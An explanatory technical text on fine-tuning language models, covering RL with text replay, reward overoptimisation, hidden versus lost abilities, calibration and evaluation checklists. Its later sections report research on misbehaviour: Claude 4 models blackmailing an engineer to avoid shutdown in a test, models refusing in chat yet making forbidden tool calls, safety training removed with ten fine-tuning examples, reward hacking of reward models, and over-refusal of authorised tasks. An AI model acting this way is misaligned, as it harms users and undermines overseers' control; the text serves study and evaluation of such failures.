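Song and colleagues also tried RL without text but with a KL penalty towards the starting model. The strongest of three penalties limited the rise in text loss but substantially reduced mathematical accuracy and coverage. All five mixtures, from 0.2% to 5% text, scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than any run with a penalty. However, weaker penalties gave better coding accuracy, and the strongest gave the best coding coverage. The comparison also favours text because a penalty can at best preserve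 what the starting model knows, while training on text can add to that knowledge. The comparison did not include a KL penalty on the text itself, which worked well in SFT with replay.

Unified training may also help with the next task. All the models were next trained with RL on coding problems, without any text. The model that had earlier trained with 5% text then solved 32.7% of one set of programming problems and 25.0% of another, compared with 29.8% and 22.9% for the staged model, even though the staged model had started this stage ahead.

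### When a text loss interferes with RL

Adding a text-prediction loss to RL can also seriously harm performance. Wang, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration*, using models with an extra module that predicts tokens beyond the next one. Developers often train this module during RL but stop its gradient from reaching the main model. When the researchers let the gradient through with the usual cross-entropy loss, MiMo-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 58.9% to 47.7%. The score of GLM-4.5-Air, which uses 12B of its 106B parameters for each token, fell from 65.9% to 54.8%.

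Their explanation resembles the bound on forgetting in midtraining. Let $g_{\text{RL}}$ be the RL gradient and $g_{\text{aux}}$ the gradient of the added loss, with weight $\lambda$. If $L$ limits how quickly the RL gradient can change, the added loss changes the guaranteed improvement from a step with learning rate $\eta$ by

$$\eta\lambda(1-L\eta)\,g_{\text{RL}}\cdot g_{\text{aux}} - \frac{L\eta^2\lambda^2}{2}\,\|g_{\text{aux}}\|^2$$

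The second term always counts against the added loss, so the loss helps only if the two gradients agree enough. Here they hardly agreed, because cross-entropy made every sampled answer more probable, whether right or wrong. In the example with eight summaries, a common variant of MaxRL subtracts 1 from each weight, which gives the two passing summaries a weight of 3 and the six failures a weight of −1. Cross-entropy gives all eight a weight of 1. If the scores are similar in size and otherwise unrelated, the agreement between the two gradients is proportional to $3+3-6=0$, so only the harmful second term remains.

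The damage in the multi-token experiments is not direct evidence against unified training, because the methods differ. Unified training predicts the next token rather than tokens further ahead, and it trains only on the model's correct answers and on text from outside sources. But the second term applies to any added gradient, including the gradient from general text, so adding text that has little to do with the task will probably lower the reward somewhat.

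A fixed weight may also stop working as training continues. When Wang and colleagues trained the extra module on the RL objective instead, performance improved at first but later fell because the two gradients became less aligned. Adjusting the weight throughout training raised MiMo-7B's average to 61.7%, compared with 58.9% when the module's gradient was blocked. Removing text halfway through RL may help for a similar reason, though nobody has tested this directly.

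### Graded rewards and human preferences

Summaries are rarely just right or wrong. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every possible threshold as a separate pass mark. Their method, TailRL, maximises the log-probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds:

$$J(\theta) = \int_0^1 \log \Pr_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)>\tau\big]\,d\tau$$

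At each threshold, the responses that exceed it share one unit of credit equally. Suppose three summaries have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, so each gets $0.2/3\approx0.07$. The better two share the next 0.3, adding 0.15 to each, and the best one alone gets the last 0.4. The final weights are about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62. The best summary gets 69% of the total weight, compared with 56% if weights were proportional to rewards. As with MaxRL, the average update equals an SFT update on a fixed target distribution, so unified training can also use graded rewards.

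TailRL's emphasis on rare, high rewards can keep a model from settling for a safe answer. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a 1.7B Qwen3 model to make programs run faster. The reward was the speed-up, or zero if the program was incorrect. With two ordinary RL methods, the model learned to copy the original program, which earned a reward of about 1. With TailRL, it wrote incorrect programs more often but reached an average reward of 2.92.

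TailRL could be risky with human preferences because a reward model sometimes gives a high score to a bad response, and TailRL would increase the weight of such responses if they are rare. Reward-model scores also have no natural upper or lower limit, so a developer would have to convert them to a scale from 0 to 1, and stretching one part of that scale changes the weights.

Neither TailRL nor unified training has been tested this way yet. Ramasubramanian and colleagues used image, maze, screen-clicking and programming tasks, and Song and colleagues used only rewards that came from checking answers. For a task like the tenant's summary, there is much more direct evidence for PPO-ptx.

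### Turning text prediction into RL

Other researchers have kept the RL objective and applied it to pretraining text. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong et al., 2025), the model is given the beginning of a text, reasons about what comes next, and predicts the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the real text and 0 otherwise. Because the text supplies the correct answers, the method needs no human labels.

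Dong and colleagues started from a 14B model that had learned to reason by training on a stronger model's answers. They trained it further on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, using a 1.5B model to filter out tokens easy to predict. Of the hardest held-out tokens, the starting model predicted 20.4% correctly by ordinary prediction, and the new model predicted 23.8% correctly after reasoning. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

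The new model also did better after further RL on mathematics, scoring 58.3% compared with the original's 52.7%. But it had already been ahead by 5.1 points before this RL, and the lead grew by only half a point, or one question on a 200-question test. Ordinary next-token training on the same text reduced the original model's score from 51.2% to 10.7%, and later RL raised it only to 13.0%. The drop suggests that training on plain text made the model lose its habit of reasoning before it answered, so next-token training is a weak baseline here.

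The method takes far more compute per token than ordinary pretraining. Each of its 1,000 updates used 256 positions in the text, with eight attempts at each. Each attempt could run to about 8,000 tokens, so the model could generate about 64,000 tokens to learn from one position. The whole run covered about 256,000 positions, roughly half as many as the 124M puzzle model processed in a single pretraining update.

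*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer target. Its models predict the next sentence, or a missing sentence between two known passages, and another model judges whether the prediction has the same meaning as the real text. The base models first needed SFT to follow the instructions for this task. The new training then raised the 4B Qwen3 model's score on graduate-level science questions from 31.3% to 39.4%, and its pass@1 on a mathematics competition from 20.6% to 27.2%.

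After ordinary RL on mathematics, the model with this extra training scored 29.9% on the same competition and the model without it scored 27.6%, so most of the advantage disappeared. The training text also included selected mathematics questions and answers, which may explain part of the gain. Predicting whole sentences takes less compute per word of text, but each update still involved 4,096 attempts of up to 8,192 tokens, and the judge had to read every prediction. Li and colleagues did not test whether using the same compute for longer ordinary RL would have worked better.

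Both methods make the pretraining objective more like the RL objective, but they still reward the model for predicting the text. Developers therefore need demonstrations or preferences to train it toward different outputs.

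## Checking the model outside its fine-tuning data

The fine-tuning loss doesn't measure abilities outside the fine-tuning data, so a developer has to compare the finished model with its base model, and preferably with the SFT model too, on other data.

### What to measure

| Check | How to measure it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | Human ratings or automatic tests on new prompts | Whether fine-tuning worked |
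| General abilities | Benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and safety, read one by one | Forgetting |
| General text | Next-token loss on held-out documents, without a chat template | Drift from pretraining |
| Repeated sampling | Pass@k at several values of k, and variety among responses | Loss of coverage |
| Calibration | The model's confidence against its accuracy | Overconfidence |
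| Unfamiliar prompts | Other languages, formats and topics, and tasks with tools | Behaviour tied to the training prompts |

The benchmarks should cover instruction following and safety because training can weaken them separately. Hou and colleagues describe TRACE, a benchmark in which chat models became less capable in general, less safe and worse at following instructions after training on a series of new tasks.

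Both models should answer the same questions with and without worked examples in the prompt, as in the InstructGPT comparison. A five-point drop on a small test may be chance, because at a score of 60% on 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points for each model. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is 1.1 points.

Loss on general text takes little compute to measure and gives an early warning, but it doesn't show what has gone wrong. The loss can rise because the model has forgotten something, or because it now assigns more probability to an assistant's reply where a web page would continue its text.

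### Why a rising reward is not enough

As RLHF changes the policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike those it was trained on. Suppose a model summarises a landlord's messages for a tenant, and labellers preferred the more detailed of the SFT model's short summaries. The policy may then learn to copy the landlord's pleasantries into a 90-word summary. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the reward keeps rising in this way while the tenant's opinion of the summaries falls.

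*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats the reward model's loss of accuracy during reinforcement learning as a distribution shift problem. With unlimited comparisons of responses from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, the reward model would become the best possible fit to preferences about those responses. Unless it can represent human preferences exactly, the best fit for the current policy's responses will generally be different, and more comparisons of SFT responses cannot remove that difference.

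Their correction gives each old comparison a weight and retrains the reward model, with no new labels. If $\pi_i$ is the current policy, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write the preferred summary and twice as likely to write the rejected one, that comparison gets six times the weight. Comparisons between responses that the policy no longer writes get almost no weight. The researchers alternate between training the policy and retraining the reward model. Each time, they also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model, because the new reward model should be more accurate near the latest policy.

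The table shows how often an 8B reward model, standing in for human judges, preferred each model's responses to reference responses.

| Model and task | SFT | Ordinary RL | With correction, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
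| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Much of the gain may come from moving the reference point. In a separate set of single runs with the 1B model, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the moving reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. The weighting was also very mild, because the researchers raised the raw weights, which vary enormously between long responses, to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of six into 1.002 and a weight of a million into 1.014. Ordinary PPO with a weaker KL penalty did not match the full method.

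Reweighting also cannot provide information about kinds of responses missing from the old comparisons, so the final test on the target task needs people to compare the finished model's own responses. These new comparisons also show how often the reward model still agrees with people, and therefore whether further RLHF against it is worthwhile.

### Lost abilities and hidden ones

A poor score outside the target task can have three causes, which call for different remedies.

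| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A lost ability | The model no longer knows the French for "boiler" | Neither worked examples nor brief retraining brings back the base model's score |
| A hidden ability | Asked to translate a French letter, the model summarises it | Worked examples, a different prompt or brief retraining brings the score back |
| A behaviour that never spread | The model refuses a harmful request in chat but carries it out when it has a tool | The same request in formats that training did not include |

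Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed an explanation for hidden abilities in which a model implicitly infers the task from the prompt, and fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. Suppose the wording of a prompt favours translation over summarising by 20 to 1. If the base model has no prior preference, it translates 95% of the time. If fine-tuning shifts the prior odds to 100 to 1 in favour of summarising, without changing the model's knowledge of French, the combined odds become 20 to 100 and the model translates only 17% of the time. If each example translation in the prompt then multiplies the odds of translation by ten, two examples bring the figure back to 95%.

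Brief retraining may help when prompts don't. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

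To test whether the facts had survived, the researchers took checkpoints from this second stage, retrained each for one pass on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the last one. The two halves had no people in common, so retraining could not have supplied the answers, and a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero.

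The same group removed the safety training of Llama 2 7B Chat with ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and the rate at which it resisted harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model brought the rate back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence of a hidden ability, since ten examples might also teach a skill as simple as refusal from scratch. For such simple skills, a developer should give the same brief retraining to a model that never had the skill and compare the two.

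Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied how so many facts can disappear at once. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, whose answers came from separate halves of a list, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came only from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without any replay, and then slowly declined. The researchers split the change in the model's scores for each old fact $a$ into two parts:

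$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change for all the old facts of the same type, such as home towns, and $v_a(t)$ is the change specific to one fact. Suppose the right town scores 5, another old town scores 3 and a town from the new data scores 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every town in the new data, the new town scores highest, with 6, but the right town still scores higher than the other old one. Subtracting the shared change puts the right town back on top. In the transformer, this removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline.

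Recall recovers because the network rescales its internal states to a fixed size. With this rescaling, a large shared shift shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another, including the new facts. Once the model has learned those details for the new people, training reduces the shift, and the model can recall the old facts again.

In OLMo 2 1B, which had learned its old facts from real text, the shift did not always reverse. Recall of those facts recovered after the model learned arbitrary facts about invented people, but not after it learned the manufacturers of real products. The type of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared shift probably stayed useful. Removing the largest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of the facts that seemed forgotten in the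 product run were therefore still in the model, but further training would not have made them recallable. This is only one small model, but the result is a good reason to test several checkpoints, because a single one may fall in the middle of a temporary collapse in recall.

### Generalisation and diversity after RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of how well SFT and RLHF generalise to new inputs. It used LLaMA 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. Models trained to summarise Reddit posts also had to summarise news articles, and models trained on simple instructions also had to follow instructions with several steps.

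RLHF beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On news articles, the two lost about the same amount of performance, so RLHF did better mostly because it was already better on familiar inputs. It lost much less performance than SFT only on the multi-step instructions, the largest shift in the study. The reward model also generalized well to new inputs, predicting human preferences with 75.8% accuracy on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news. In RLHF, it is less reliable on unfamiliar responses than on unfamiliar prompts.

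To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of one post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in word sequences and in meaning as measured by sentence embeddings. A third measure, which counts contradictions between responses, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. Picking the best of 16 SFT samples with the same reward model did not have this effect, so the reward model alone does not explain it. A stronger KL penalty reduced diversity further, even though it should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model.

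More recent studies of mathematics use pass@k, which counts diversity only when it leads to a right answer. A model that phrases one mistaken idea in 16 ways can score well on word-sequence diversity without improving its pass@16. Open-ended writing has no such check, so developers have to measure diversity and quality separately. Low diversity matters for fiction, generating test cases, and any later training that relies on sampling.

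### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. To test this, a developer groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. For example, if half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time, the average gap is five percentage points.

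RL can undo the calibration that pretraining rewards. Suppose a set of questions look alike to the model, and answer A is right for 70% of them and B for the rest. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If RL then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.4/0.1} \approx 55$, which raises its probability to 99%. The model now answers correctly more often, but A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model's confidence in A is 29 points too high.

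A developer can partly correct this by dividing the model's log-odds by a constant fitted on held-out questions. Dividing by 5.7 brings the model's probability back to 70% here, but on a set where A is right 90% of the time, it would give 86%. The calculation describes an ideal optimum, so the developer has to measure the actual gap on the finished model. In a chat product, the developer should also test the confidence the model expresses in words, because users never see the probabilities.

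### Predicting what people do

Fine-tuning also makes models worse at imitating people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They measured the probability that models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families assigned to each participant's choices.

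Base models did better than their fine-tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both differences are small, but among instruction-tuned Qwen models the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models improved. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Giving the models each participant's age, nationality and other details hardly helped.

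Overconfidence explains only part of the loss. After fine-tuning, each model's most probable answer also matched people's choices less often, which would not have happened if fine-tuning had only sharpened the probabilities. The loss is not inevitable, since Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from such experiments, got better at predicting people's responses in experiments it had not been trained on.

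This is a loss for anyone who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents, play a patient for trainee psychiatrists, or predict students' mistakes. A researcher with one of these aims should test the base model before choosing a chat model. The tenant loses nothing, and in mathematics, reproducing common human errors would be a fault.

### Safety training that stops at chat

Some training works on the training prompts but does not generalise to other prompts. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that after safety training on chat prompts, a model still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools. Dubiński and colleagues group this result with their own cases of conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves again when prompts resemble the harmful training data.

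Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and posed each one both as a chat message and as a task for a model with tools. A program then checked whether the model's tool calls broke any of 20 rules, such as a rule against requesting protected data. The last column includes only requests that the model had refused in chat.

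| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call despite refusal in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's figure is low partly because it made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. A system prompt with explicit safety rules cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3% but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. Larger commercial models have the same problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that all six leading models tested sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway.

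A model can also pass such tests by refusing too much. *AgentBoundary* (2026) therefore pairs tasks that look routine but are unauthorised with tasks that look risky but are authorised. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks. A developer who tested only the unauthorised ones would have missed the low completion rate.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the models' safety training had consisted of chat without tools. The researchers concluded that in situations this training did not cover, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave.

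They then tried several ways to reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. A much smaller set of chats, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, worked equally well and led to better results on a broader assessment of behaviour.

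Those advice chats contained no tools, so chat data can influence agentic behaviour, and format alone did not cause the earlier failure. Format still had some effect, because adding tool definitions to the RL prompts produced a small further improvement even though the tools were useless for the task.

Results on training documents are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that the benefits of the documents about those principles lasted through RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less lasting effect for the documents from the alignment pretraining study. A model similar to o4-mini was trained on 340 million tokens of them and then went through RL on mathematics, code and reasoning. The documents still affected its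 answers to multiple-choice questions like those in the original study. In chat, models trained on documents about good AI behaviour mostly scored about the same as models trained on documents about bad AI behaviour, and in agentic tasks neither differed significantly from a model trained without the documents.

The two companies used different documents, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so their results don't directly conflict. OpenAI's design is a useful example for any developer because it tests the same behaviour at increasing distances from the training data. Testing only close to the training data would have made the intervention look successful.

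### A worked scorecard

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has fine-tuned an 8B model with SFT and RLHF to summarise tenants' letters, and wants to let it send emails too.

| Check | Base model | Finished model | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that labellers accept | 24% | 92% | Fine-tuning worked |
| Reward model agrees with labellers on new pairs | – | 58% | Little better than chance |
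| Average of general benchmarks | 61% | 60% | No clear change |
| Loss on general text | 2.30 | 2.36 | Some drift |
| French to English, instruction only | 70% | 41% | Lost or hidden |
| French to English, five worked examples | 74% | 73% | Hidden |
| Working out dates, five worked examples | 66% | 45% | Lost or hidden |
| Working out dates, after brief retraining | 68% | 47% | Probably lost |
| Mathematics, pass@1 | 30% | 36% | More reliable |
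| Mathematics, pass@64 | 78% | 70% | Less coverage |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 2 points | 15 points | Overconfident |
| Harmful requests refused in chat | 8% | 97% | Safety training worked in chat |
| Unsafe email sent despite refusal in chat | – | 21% | Refusal did not spread |
| Risky-looking but authorised emails sent | – | 85% | Some over-refusal |

The benchmark average would not have shown most of these problems. A better prompt, or a few translation requests in the SFT data, is enough to fix translation. Letters about repairs and rent require working out dates, so the developer should retrain with replay text that includes date calculations. The developer can accept the drop in pass@64, because nobody will sample 64 summaries of one letter. Before any further RLHF, the developer should collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. The email tool should stay off until safety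 training includes tasks with tools and the 21% rate has fallen on requests that were not in the training data.
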